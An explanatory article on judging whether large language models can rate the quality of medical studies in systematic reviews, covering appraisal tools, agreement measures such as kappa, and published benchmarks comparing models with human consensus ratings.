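# Does agreement with human consensus justify using an AI model to rate research?

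## Appraisal tools, human consensus and measures of agreement

In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, decide which to include, and draw a conclusion from the whole set, often by pooling the numbers in a meta-analysis. They also rate the soundness of each included study. This takes experts a long time, so researchers have begun to try large language models as raters. They usually test a model by counting how often its rating matches one that human raters agreed on. In 2024, *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, by Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, found that models matched the human consensus on 38 to 74 percent of ratings, depending on the model and the list of questions used. These figures mean little without knowing how the human ratings were produced and what job the model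 is supposed to do.

### Why reviews rate their studies, and why two people do it

Suppose the doctors enrolling patients in a trial can see which treatment the next patient will get. They may, without quite meaning to, steer sicker patients away from the new drug, making it look better than it is. A meta-analysis that includes this trial also includes its error, and may report it with more confidence than the trial did. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes many of the reviews doctors rely on, states in its training slides *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* that incorrect studies make misleading reviews.

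The ratings also directly affect a review's numerical results. In *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, Higgins, Altman and colleagues (2011) recommended that reviewers either restrict their main analysis to trials at low risk of bias or present the results separately by level of risk. Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a trial's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. Under the first option, changing one rating can remove a trial from the main analysis.

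Cochrane makes the rating mandatory. At least two people must do it independently, and they must define in advance how they will resolve disagreements. Cochrane requires a second rater to reduce the risk of mistakes and the risk that one person's biases shape the assessment. In practice, the two compare their ratings, discuss the items on which they differ and agree on a final rating. This is the human consensus, and tests of AI models usually use it as the reference standard, the set of ratings against which researchers score the model.

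Human consensus on risk of bias is hard to verify because, as Higgins and colleagues acknowledged in 2011, it is usually impossible to know how far bias has affected the result of a particular trial. Two careful people can agree that a trial is at high risk of bias even though its result is correct. The ratings do seem to reflect real differences between trials on average, since trials that raters marked as high risk showed larger treatment effects than trials they marked as low risk. But that evidence is about groups of trials and cannot show which individual ratings are correct.

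### What the appraisal tools cover

Raters use an appraisal tool, a fixed list of questions about how researchers carried out or reported a study. Five of these tools matter for the tests of AI models on medical evidence.

PRISMA has 27 items for checking whether a systematic review reports what readers need to know, such as how it searched for studies. AMSTAR has 11 items for checking whether the review used sound methods. Raters answer the items in both tools with yes, no or not applicable. PRECIS-2 rates nine aspects of a clinical trial's design, each on a scale from 1 (very explanatory, meaning that the trial tests whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions) to 5 (very pragmatic, meaning that it tests whether the treatment works in ordinary care). PRECIS-2 scores describe the kind of trial, so a high score is no better than a low one.

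RoB 1 and RoB 2 are Cochrane's older and newer tools for rating risk of bias in randomized trials. With RoB 1, a rater describes what the researchers did about matters such as blinding and missing data, then judges the risk of bias on each item as low, high or unclear. With RoB 2, the rater answers narrower questions about one result of the trial, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

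These tools require very different amounts of judgement, so high agreement on one may only mean that its questions are easy. A rater can often settle a PRISMA item by finding the right sentence in the paper. For a RoB item, the rater must also decide whether what happened was likely to distort the result. Higgins and colleagues, who designed RoB 1, knew that this would lower agreement. They remarked that it is easier to see whether more than 20 percent of patients dropped out than to decide whether a dropout rate of 21 percent introduces an important risk of bias. They chose the harder question anyway, because a trial with fewer dropouts can still have a biased result.

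### From signalling questions to a RoB 2 rating

Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, noted that raters using RoB 1 judged few trials to be at low risk, often fell back on "unclear", and made only moderately reliable judgements. RoB 2 therefore breaks the overall judgement into smaller signalling questions. There are 22, by the count of Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) in *ROBOTO2*, and they cover five domains: the randomization process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Raters can answer yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. The rule treats "probably yes" as "yes" and "probably no" as "no".

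The domain on randomization has three questions. Was the allocation sequence random? Did it stay hidden until patients had entered the trial and received their assignment? Do differences between the groups at the start suggest that something went wrong? Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, set out how the answers combine:

| Sequence hidden? | Sequence random? | Starting differences suggest a problem? | Proposed rating |
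|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no information | No or no information | Low risk |
| Yes | Yes or no information | Yes | Some concerns |
| Yes | No | Any answer | Some concerns |
| No information | Any answer | No or no information | Some concerns |
| No information | Any answer | Yes | High risk |
| No | Any answer | Any answer | High risk |

One trial quoted in that guidance gave newborns who needed resuscitation room air if they were born on an even date and pure oxygen if born on an odd date. Allocation by date is not random, so the answer to the question about the sequence is "no". Anyone who knew the date also knew which treatment the next baby would get, so the answer to the question about concealment is "no" or "probably no". The proposed rating is then high risk, however similar the two groups looked.

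The other four domains work the same way, each with its own questions and rules. The overall rating is the worst of the five domain ratings, except that raters may give an overall rating of "high risk" when several domains are rated "some concerns". They may also override a proposed rating at any stage if they give their reasons.

RoB 2 applies a mechanical rule to answers that require judgement. D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, faced this problem while reviewing remote therapies for alcohol and drug use. One signalling question asks about departures from the planned treatment that arose because of the trial itself, which many trial reports did not address. The team decided to answer "no" or "probably no" in these cases, so a trial could still be rated low risk. Had they answered "no information", the proposed rating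 for that domain would have been "some concerns", and since the worst domain sets the overall rating, no trial with that answer could have been rated low risk overall. Both readings are defensible, so two equally careful raters can give the same trial different overall ratings because they interpret missing information differently.

### Measures of agreement

Accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of a rater's ratings that are identical to the reference standard. Inter-rater agreement is calculated the same way, but from the ratings of two raters who worked separately, with neither treated as correct. Both measures are easy to understand but can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the others.

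In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, the human consensus rates 20 as high risk and 80 as low risk. Rater A answers "low" every time without reading the trials. Rater B reads them, identifies 15 of the 20 high-risk trials, and wrongly marks 15 of the 80 low-risk trials as high.

| | Rater A (always "low") | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk trials rated high | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Low-risk trials rated low | 80 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
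| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 75% |
| Specificity | 100% | 81% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's coefficient (AC1) | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive (here, high-risk) cases that the rater identifies, and specificity is the same share for negative cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A rater who gives every trial the same answer, or tosses a coin, can expect a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

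Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get chance agreement, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each answer and adds the products. The consensus has 80 percent "low" and Rater A has 100 percent, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. Observed agreement is also 0.80, so kappa is zero. For Rater B, who answers "low" 70 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Researchers commonly call values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair and up to 0.60 moderate. These labels are conventions and don't reflect how much agreement a given use requires. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters, and weighted kappa gives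 partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every trial, if one answer is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 4 trials in 100 as high risk and have one of those in common. They agree on 94 trials, but chance agreement is 0.92, so kappa is only 0.22. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient that avoids this problem by changing only how chance agreement is calculated. With two possible answers, it is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' shares of "high". Here π is 0.04, so chance agreement falls to 0.08 and the coefficient is 0.94. This coefficient is called AC1, and a weighted version, AC2, gives partial credit for near misses.

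The last row of the table shows a drawback of Gwet's coefficient, which is higher for Rater A, who read nothing, than for Rater B. A low kappa next to a high Gwet coefficient may therefore mean that the raters are good and the sample is lopsided, or that a rater hardly distinguishes between trials. Sensitivity and specificity separate the two cases.

### How far trained raters agree with each other

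Early agreement figures for RoB 1 were modest. In 2011 Higgins and colleagues cited kappas of 0.32 for the item on incomplete outcome data and 0.13 for the item on selective reporting, which users had found the hardest to judge.

The signalling questions of RoB 2 were supposed to improve agreement. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply the tool to one outcome from each of 70 trials. Fleiss' kappa for the overall rating was 0.16. Agreement was highest in the randomization domain, at 0.45. For deviations from the intended treatment, it was 0.04 in trials assessed on the effect of assigning people to a treatment, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. The remaining domains lay between 0.22 and 0.30. The lower agreement on the overall rating than on most domains is unsurprising,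 because one divergent answer in any domain can change the overall rating. The raters had substantial expertise in systematic reviews and spent an average of 28 minutes on each outcome, so neither inexperience nor haste is a good explanation for the low agreement.

A second experiment suggests that shared instructions make a large difference. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, again used four raters, this time on 16 trials from a single Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a pilot on five studies, the overall kappa was −0.15. The team then wrote a document on how to answer each signalling question for this condition and treatment. Using it, the raters reached a kappa of 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other eleven, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes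 to 41. The pilot and the document together took about 40 hours. Sixteen trials is a small sample, and some of the gain may come from practice. Still, 0.42 is far above 0.16, and the document gave the raters a common reading of the questions. A model tested without such a document is not told how the human team read them.

Chintalapati and colleagues measured agreement on the signalling questions themselves. Two annotators answered all 22 questions for 20 trial reports, with a kappa of 0.40. The software they used showed both of them a language model's suggested answers, which may have raised their agreement. Even on these "reasonably factual" questions, then, agreement between experts is limited.

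All these figures compare individuals, but a reference standard normally comes from a group. *Reliability of the PEDro scale for rating quality of randomized controlled trials* compares the reliability of individual and consensus ratings for an 11-item tool used mostly on physiotherapy trials. Kappas for the items ranged from 0.36 to 0.80 between individual raters, and from 0.50 to 0.79 between consensus ratings produced by separate groups of two or three people. Consensus raised the bottom of the range and left the top almost unchanged, but on some items a second group would still often have reached a different rating.

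Comparing a model's accuracy with a human's also favours the human when that person is one of the two raters whose discussion produced the consensus and the model took no part. On a yes/no item where both raters agree, their shared answer normally becomes the consensus, so both are scored as correct. Where they differ, one of them must still match the consensus. Two raters who agree on 80 percent of items will therefore average 90 percent accuracy against their own consensus, whether or not the consensus is correct.

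### Four jobs for a model

Whether a model is accurate enough depends on the job. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, found none of their four models reliable enough to work alone, but thought that supervised models might help sort trials for manual review or act as a second assessor.

When an AI model is the sole rater, with no human checking its ratings, the direction of its errors matters as much as their number. If reviewers keep only low-risk trials, wrongly rating a trial "low" lets a flawed trial into the analysis, while wrongly rating one "high" excludes a sound trial. Rater A and Rater B had the same accuracy, but Rater A would have let in all 20 of the high-risk trials and Rater B only five.

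An AI model used as a second rater helps when it is right where the human is wrong, because the two discuss the items on which they differ. Suppose the human gets 90 of 100 yes/no items right. One model is 85 percent accurate but repeats all ten of the human's mistakes and adds five of its own. The pair will discuss only those five items and correct none of the human's mistakes. Another model is only 70 percent accurate, but none of its 30 errors falls on an item the human got wrong. The pair will discuss 40 items, including all ten of the human's mistakes. The less accurate model is the more useful second rater, provided there is time for 40 discussions and the human keeps the correct answer on the 30 items where the model is wrong.

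A filter rates every item first and defers the hard ones, meaning it passes them to a human. It identifies hard items by disagreement, for example between several models or between repeated runs of one model. Woelfle and colleagues are right that accuracy on the remaining items must be read together with the share deferred, since a filter that defers nearly everything can be very accurate on the few easy items it keeps. A model's overall accuracy does not predict how well deferral will work, because that depends on how many of the errors are among the deferred items. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 items and the filter defers 30. If all 20 errors are among the deferred items, the remaining 70 ratings are all correct. If the errors are spread evenly, the remaining ratings are still only 80 percent accurate.

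Finally, researchers may use a model's scores only in aggregate, to estimate the share of high-risk trials in a whole field or the average grade of the papers that an AI system writes. Errors in opposite directions then cancel. In the earlier example of 100 trials with 20 at high risk, two models could both have 80 percent accuracy but report different totals. The first misses ten high-risk trials and wrongly flags ten others, so it reports the correct total of 20. The second flags all 20 high-risk trials but wrongly flags 20 others, so it reports 40, twice the correct total. The second would still be the better choice as the sole rater screening out flawed trials for a meta-analysis, because it misses none.

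A consistent bias matters less when the researcher only wants to compare two groups. The second model flags a quarter of low-risk trials as high-risk, so a field with 20 percent of its trials at high risk shows up as 40 percent, and a field with 40 percent shows up as 55. The fields stay in the same order, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. This holds only if the model errs at the same rate in both groups. If it rates one group more leniently, for example because its ratings favour the writing style of AI systems, averaging over more papers will not remove the error.

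## The 2024 benchmark: five models and three appraisal tools

Woelfle and colleagues built their benchmark from existing human ratings of 112 systematic reviews in pediatric surgery and 56 randomized trials. Two British pediatric surgeons had rated the reviews with PRISMA and AMSTAR, although the second surgeon's individual ratings are missing for 15 reviews. An experienced systematic reviewer and a second rater had rated each trial with PRECIS-2. The second rater was either a senior epidemiologist or one of two master's students trained in the tool. Each pair of raters had also reached a consensus, which gave up to 3,024 ratings for PRISMA, 1,232 for AMSTAR and 504 for PRECIS-2.

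None of the three tools rates risk of bias in trials, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about the risk-of-bias ratings that Cochrane requires.

The five models were Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and the open model Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral AI. Woelfle and colleagues queried them between July 2023 and April 2024. In each prompt, they told the model it was an expert, gave it instructions for the appraisal tool and included the paper. For every item, the model had to quote relevant passages, explain its reasoning and then give a rating. The models often left out quotes, but the ones they gave were nearly always genuine, with a median similarity to the source of 99 percent, so invented evidence is not the main reason for the errors below.

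For PRECIS-2, the researchers merged scores 1 and 2 into "explanatory" and scores 4 and 5 into "pragmatic", so a model that gave a 4 counted as correct when the human consensus was a 5.

### Accuracy and kappa by tool

The table gives each rater's accuracy against the human consensus, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Rater | PRISMA | AMSTAR | PRECIS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater 1 | 89% (0.81) | 89% (0.80) | 75% (0.57) |
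| Claude 3 Opus | 70% (0.51) | 74% (0.56) | 45% (0.12) |
| Claude 2 | 70% (0.51) | 63% (0.39) | 44% (0.01) |
| GPT-4 | 69% (0.45) | 70% (0.45) | 38% (0.02) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% (0.42) | 59% (0.34) | 48% (0.05) |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% (0.40) | 53% (0.27) | 55% (0.04) |

Every model did worse than the human on every tool. Woelfle and colleagues attributed the differences in performance between tools to the tools' complexity. Many AMSTAR items can be rated by looking for phrases such as "grey literature", but raters can't judge how pragmatic a trial is that way, as PRECIS-2 requires. The humans also had trouble with PRECIS-2. Working separately, they agreed on 57 percent of its ratings, compared with 91 percent for PRISMA and 88 percent for AMSTAR.

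Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, found a similar pattern with other tools. Two models and human raters agreed more closely on the simple scoring lists PEDro and CASP than on AMSTAR 2 and RoB 2. But the study's measure also counts agreement between the two models, so the result is weak evidence about agreement with humans.

On PRECIS-2, accuracy and kappa rank the models differently. GPT-3.5 is the most accurate at 55 percent, but its kappa is 0.04. Claude 3 Opus is ten points less accurate but has a higher kappa of 0.12. This is probably because the sample contained mostly pragmatic trials. A model that leans towards pragmatic scores will often be right about such a sample, just as Rater A was by always answering "low".

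Woelfle and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had a leaning of this kind. Their version of kappa also weights it heavily, because confusing explanatory with pragmatic counts four times as much as any other mismatch. Claude 3 Opus is the only model whose 95 percent confidence interval for kappa (0.06 to 0.19) excludes zero. This is some evidence that it could distinguish between trials, but not nearly well enough to be useful.

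The table isn't a fair comparison of Anthropic's models with OpenAI's, because the models were given different material. Claude 3 Opus received images of the pages, while the other models received only text. For GPT-3.5, the researchers copied the text by hand from web pages, and tables were missing from 49 of the 112 reviews. For PRECIS-2, three models got one page of instructions, GPT-4 got that page plus several more from the article that introduced the tool, and Claude 2 got the whole article and an eight-page toolkit. GPT-4 and Claude 2 had the longest instructions and the lowest accuracy on PRECIS-2. The extra pages may have lowered their accuracy, or they might have done badly anyway.

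Later work confirms that the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the same reviews with and without the checklist text. Average accuracy was about 79 percent with the checklist and 45 percent without it.

### Human raters scored against their own consensus

Human rater 1 helped to write the answer key for PRECIS-2, which may partly explain why this rater's score of 75 percent was far higher than any model's.

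The two human raters gave the same PRECIS-2 rating on 288 of 504 items, or 57 percent. If both this count and the accuracy figures use the merged categories, and if every rating the two already shared became the consensus, then each rater had 288 matches before discussion. Rater 1 matched the consensus on 379 items, so the pair must have adopted rater 1's rating on 91 of the 216 items they disagreed on. Rater 2 matched on 369 (73 percent), so they must have adopted rater 2's rating on 81. On the remaining 44, they must have settled on a rating that neither had given at first, such as a middle score between "explanatory" and "pragmatic". If they had always chosen one of the two original ratings, their average accuracy would have been (288 + 108) / 504, or 79 percent.

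A third person who took no part in the discussion would not have had this advantage. That person's accuracy would probably have been nearer to 57 percent than to 75, but this is a guess, because a consensus may be easier or harder to match than one colleague's ratings. A later section describes a statistical test that deals with this properly by leaving one rater out of the standard.

GPT-3.5's accuracy of 55 percent was close to the human raters' 57 percent, but its kappa was only 0.04, compared with 0.29 between the two humans. The raters' part in the consensus inflated their accuracy, and the lopsided sample inflated the model's, so the gap in accuracy between them means very little.

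For PRISMA and AMSTAR, the choice of baseline hardly matters. The two surgeons agreed with each other (91 and 88 percent) about as often as they matched the consensus (89 or 90 percent), and the models scored clearly below both figures. In the PRISMA data, the surgeons agreed with each other on 2,384 items, but surgeon 2 matched the consensus on only 2,367. On at least 17 items, therefore, the consensus differs from the rating both surgeons gave. Either they both changed their minds or the records contain errors.

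The same problem affects newer work. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) broke two checklists for reporting trials into 119 narrow questions. Two annotators answered them for 50 articles and then reconciled their answers. On Gwet's AC1, their initial answers agreed with each other at 0.782 and with the reconciled answers at 0.893 and 0.891. An automated pipeline, in which one model finds the relevant passages and GPT-5 answers the questions, scored 0.796. That is slightly above the annotators' agreement with each other and well below their agreement with the reconciled answers.

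Jiang and colleagues also ran a comparison on six articles that both annotators had rated. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.841, while the pipeline agreed with the reconciled answers at only 0.684. The score rose to 0.763 when GPT-5 worked from passages that experts had picked out, which was still below the agreement between annotators. Six articles are very few, but this is the fairer comparison.

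Vowels and Cummins (2026) used this data set to test Kurate, their own system for rating published studies. They took 0.89 as a realistic score for an individual expert. Kurate scored 0.94 on trial protocols and 0.81 on articles reporting results, so it seems to beat the expert on protocols but not on results articles. With 0.782 as the human figure, it would beat the expert on both. Neither comparison is reliable, since Kurate answers only 9 of the 119 questions for protocols and 15 for results articles, as Vowels and Cummins acknowledge.

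### Combining models and deferring disagreements

Woelfle and colleagues also tested whether agreement between runs could identify the items the models were likely to rate correctly. They combined nine runs, two from each model except GPT-4, which they ran once because of its cost. If enough runs gave the same rating, the researchers accepted it. Otherwise, they deferred the item to a human. The table shows the accuracy of the accepted ratings, with the share of items deferred in brackets.

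| Runs that had to agree | PRISMA | AMSTAR | PRECIS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 75% (4%) | 74% (6%) | 64% (18%) |
| 6 of 9 | 79% (19%) | 77% (25%) | 69% (53%) |
| 7 of 9 | 83% (35%) | 81% (47%) | 71% (68%) |
| 8 of 9 | 86% (53%) | 83% (67%) | 75% (79%) |
| 9 of 9 | 88% (74%) | 89% (84%) | 79% (88%) |

These figures come from the preprint. In the journal version, Woelfle and colleagues report the lowest deferral rate for PRECIS-2 as 29 percent instead of 18 percent.

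A simple majority vote helped a little on PRISMA. Even if every deferred item counts as an error, the vote got 72 percent of all ratings right, against 70 percent for the best single model. On AMSTAR, the vote got 70 percent by the same calculation, which is worse than Claude 3 Opus alone.

The rising accuracy shows that disagreement between runs identifies harder items. At the strictest setting, Woelfle and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the models and human performance. That comparison favors the models, because their 88 percent accuracy on PRISMA covers only the 776 items on which all nine runs agreed, presumably the easier ones, while the human's 89 percent covers all 3,024. The human may well have scored higher than 89 percent on those 776.

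All nine runs agreed with each other but not with the human consensus on 97 PRISMA items, or one in eight of those they kept. A filter that relies on disagreement between runs cannot catch these errors.

A model's consistency across repeated runs is also a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-3.5 gave the same PRISMA rating twice on 94 percent of items, more often than any other model, but it was the least accurate of the five.

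### Why a weak model can be a useful second rater

The best results came from pairing one human with one model and keeping the ratings they agreed on. A second human would decide the rest. For rater 1 on PRISMA, the accuracy of the agreed ratings ranged from 89 percent with GPT-4 (25 percent of items deferred) to 96 percent with Claude 2 (35 percent deferred).

The AMSTAR results show what makes a model a good partner for a human rater. Rater 1 made 136 errors with this tool. The pair misses an error only if the model gives the same wrong rating, so the number missed can be calculated from the published counts.

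| Partner for rater 1 | Model's own accuracy | Deferred | Accuracy of ratings that stood | Rater 1's errors that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 74% | 30% | 95% | 39 |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 27% | 91% | 79 |
| Claude 2 | 63% | 39% | 93% | 50 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59% | 44% | 95% | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 52% | 96% | 24 |

GPT-3.5 was the worst rater, but it let the fewest errors through when paired with a human. A partner that disagrees often is useful only if it agrees with a larger share of the human's right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose a human is right on 90 of 100 yes/no items and the second rater tosses a coin. The coin will match about 45 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, so the ratings they agree on are still 90 percent accurate, and half the items go to another human with no gain in accuracy. GPT-3.5 agreed with 51 percent of rater 1's correct ratings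 and only 18 percent of the incorrect ones. GPT-4 was much more accurate on its own, but it repeated at least 58 percent of rater 1's errors.

GPT-4 shared many of the surgeons' errors, repeating at least 70 percent of rater 1's on PRISMA. It may have misread the same passages, or it and the surgeon may both have been right on some items where the consensus was wrong. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

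GPT-3.5 also created more work for the second human, who had to check 645 ratings to catch 112 errors, nearly six per error. With Claude 3 Opus, the second human checked 362 ratings and caught up to 97 errors, fewer than four ratings per error. A weak model can be a useful second rater, but Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model here, required less checking for each error caught.

The pairing saves an uncertain amount of work. With Claude 3 Opus, the second human would rate 30 percent of the AMSTAR items, or about three of the eleven for each review. Woelfle and colleagues concede that rating those three may still require reading most of the review. They estimate that the pairing leaves one wrong rating for about every 20 ratings it spares the second human on AMSTAR, and one for about every 25 on PRISMA.

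On PRECIS-2, the pairs deferred 70 to 76 percent of items, and only one of ten pairings was significantly more accurate than the human alone. Woelfle and colleagues concluded that pairing does not reduce the workload for this tool. The deferral rates may be too high, though. GPT-3.5 matched the consensus on 265 of the 486 ratings it completed, and rater 1 matched it on at least 361 of the same 486. Both must have matched it on at least 140 ratings, but the published count is 119. Most likely, the researchers paired the original scores from 1 to 5, so a 4 and a 5 counted as a disagreement and went to the second human, and they merged the categories only when they calculated accuracy. If so, pairing the merged scores would have deferred fewer items.

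### Reporting checklists in 2025 and 2026

The five models are now old, and several teams have since tested newer ones. Most of these studies use reporting checklists, which are the easiest case for a language model because it only has to check whether a paper contains certain information. These checklists include PRISMA 2020, which updates PRISMA, and CONSORT, the equivalent for randomized trials. The 2010 version of CONSORT has 37 sub-items.

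The best reported accuracies have risen above 80 percent. In a validation test on ten reviews, Kataoka and colleagues found that the accuracy of twelve models on PRISMA 2020 ranged from 68.5 percent (GPT-4o) to 83.0 percent (Grok-4 Fast). *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on CONSORT with 50 trials. Accuracy ranged from 67 percent for a small Llama 2 model to 84 percent for GPT-4. These figures are not directly comparable with the 63 to 70 percent in the 2024 benchmark, because the papers, items and human raters differ.

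People check a paper against a reporting checklist mainly to find what is missing, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model does this. In the first ten reviews that Kataoka and colleagues used to compare models, GPT-4o correctly identified 97 percent of the items that humans had marked as reported, but only 34 percent of the missing ones. With the same prompt, GPT-5 identified 77 percent of the reported items and 86 percent of the missing ones. The two models differ far more than their overall accuracies suggest, and GPT-5 would be the better choice for an editor looking for omissions.

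Kataoka and colleagues then ran another model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 reviews and looked at each item separately. The model's overall accuracy was 78 percent, but on 14 items it missed every omission. For instance, human raters had found that 92 of the reviews did not properly describe how they tabulated or displayed results, and the model marked all 92 as adequate.

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in 16 models, using 150 trials. Human experts had rated 70 percent of the items as compliant, so a model that always answered "compliant" would have been 70 percent accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 80.6 percent accurate, with a kappa of 0.28. Across the 16 models, kappa ranged from −0.016 to 0.282, and GPT-5 scored 0.262.

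The study's prompt asked the models to list only the items that were non-compliant or not applicable, and the researchers counted everything else as compliant. Any item that a model overlooked was therefore rated compliant, which may explain part of the bias. The kappa values are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy. When one rater gives the same answer 70 percent of the time, chance agreement cannot exceed 0.70, so an accuracy of 80.6 percent implies a kappa of at least 0.36. The published 0.28 is perhaps an average over items or articles, but even a kappa of 0.36 would indicate only fair agreement.

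This kind of leniency distorts total scores. Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, had four models use PRISMA 2020 to rate 20 reviews of acupuncture. Human experts had put average adherence at 61 percent, and the models put it between 84 and 91 percent.

The models came closer with PRIOR, a checklist for articles that summarize several systematic reviews. ChatGPT's total was 6 points too high, the smallest error of the four, although it had the lowest accuracy on single items, at 68 percent. Its errors mostly cancelled out, so it would have given a researcher the best estimate of the field's average.

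### How far models differ from one another

A journal's choice of model can change which papers it passes. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three models the same prompt and the same 20 immunology trials. Average compliance was 80.8 percent when rated by GPT-4o, 64.4 percent by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7 percent by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A journal that required 90 percent compliance would have passed five trials using GPT-4o and none using either of the other models.

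Kappa between pairs of models on individual items ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper gave its scientific background, and differed most on whether it explained why the trial had ended. These trials had no human ratings, so nobody can tell which model was closest to the experts.

GPT-4o looks like a lenient rater in most of these studies, but when Srinivasan and colleagues asked it about one CONSORT item at a time, it erred toward strictness. It recognized only 75 percent of the items that humans had marked as reported and rarely marked others as reported, so its total was roughly a fifth lower than theirs. A model's leniency therefore seems to depend on how the researchers ask the question, and perhaps on how strict the human raters are.

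Srinivasan and colleagues then ran the smaller GPT-4o mini on 21,041 trials and reported that compliance rose from 27 percent before 1990 to 57 percent after 2010. In the test, this model also missed about a quarter of the items that papers had reported, so both percentages may be too low. The rise is more believable than either percentage, provided the model errs about equally on old and new papers.

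*Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (2026) compares GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human raters on 1,423 articles, using a six-part appraisal tool. No model agreed best with the humans on all six parts. Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Newer models still have trouble with items that need judgement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) applied STROBE, a checklist for observational studies, to 17 rheumatology articles. The raters were ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, five people of varying seniority and the articles' own authors. Overall agreement was 85 percent. Both models agreed perfectly with all the human raters on items such as a study's objectives and limitations.

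Gemini 3 Pro and the senior reviewer agreed less than chance would predict on whether the article explained how it handled patients who dropped out (AC1 = −0.252). Bilgin and colleagues think the models look for an explicit statement, whereas an experienced reader works out the answer from a table or flowchart. That is plausible, but they did not examine the individual disagreements, and 17 articles are too few for a firm result on any one item.

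### Different human standards for the same checklist

A model's score also depends on which humans it has to match. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested models on 41 trials of AI tools, using the 11 items that a CONSORT extension adds for such trials. They scored the models twice, once against another team's published ratings and once against their own. The best model, a version of GPT-4, matched 86.5 percent of the published ratings and 81.6 percent of the researchers' own. Agreement between the two human teams had a kappa of 0.65.

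Human teams sometimes disagree about the rules themselves. Several CONSORT items ask about events that many trials never have, such as a change of methods after the start. When a report mentioned no such change, Srinivasan et al. considered the item not applicable and counted it as an error if the model marked it as not reported. They removed four such items from their analysis of the 21,041 trials. He et al. considered the same omission a failure to report, and the most frequent systematic error they found was that models answered "not applicable". A model that had learned one team's convention would be marked wrong on these items by the other team.

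## The older and newer Cochrane risk-of-bias tools: four models on 200 trials

In a preregistered study, Nyrhi and colleagues tested four models on rating risk of bias, which the 2024 benchmark did not cover. They used both Cochrane tools, the older RoB 1 and the newer RoB 2. The models were ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini Flash 2.0, all in versions from spring 2025. For 100 trials, the reference standard was the RoB 1 ratings in ten recent Cochrane reviews. For another 100, it was the RoB 2 ratings in six meta-analyses from leading medical journals. The models read the full report of each trial, and its protocol if the researchers had it.

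A second researcher then repeated every assessment in a new session to see how often each model gave the same rating twice. The table gives Cohen's kappa for both comparisons.

| Model | RoB 1, with humans | RoB 1, with itself | RoB 2, with humans | RoB 2, with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
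| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

On RoB 2, the 95% confidence interval for agreement with humans includes zero for all four models. Every model's ratings agreed more between runs than with the human ratings, so random variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement. But with a self-agreement of 0.34 to 0.52, a second run would change the overall rating of many trials, and therefore which trials are in a reviewer's main analysis.

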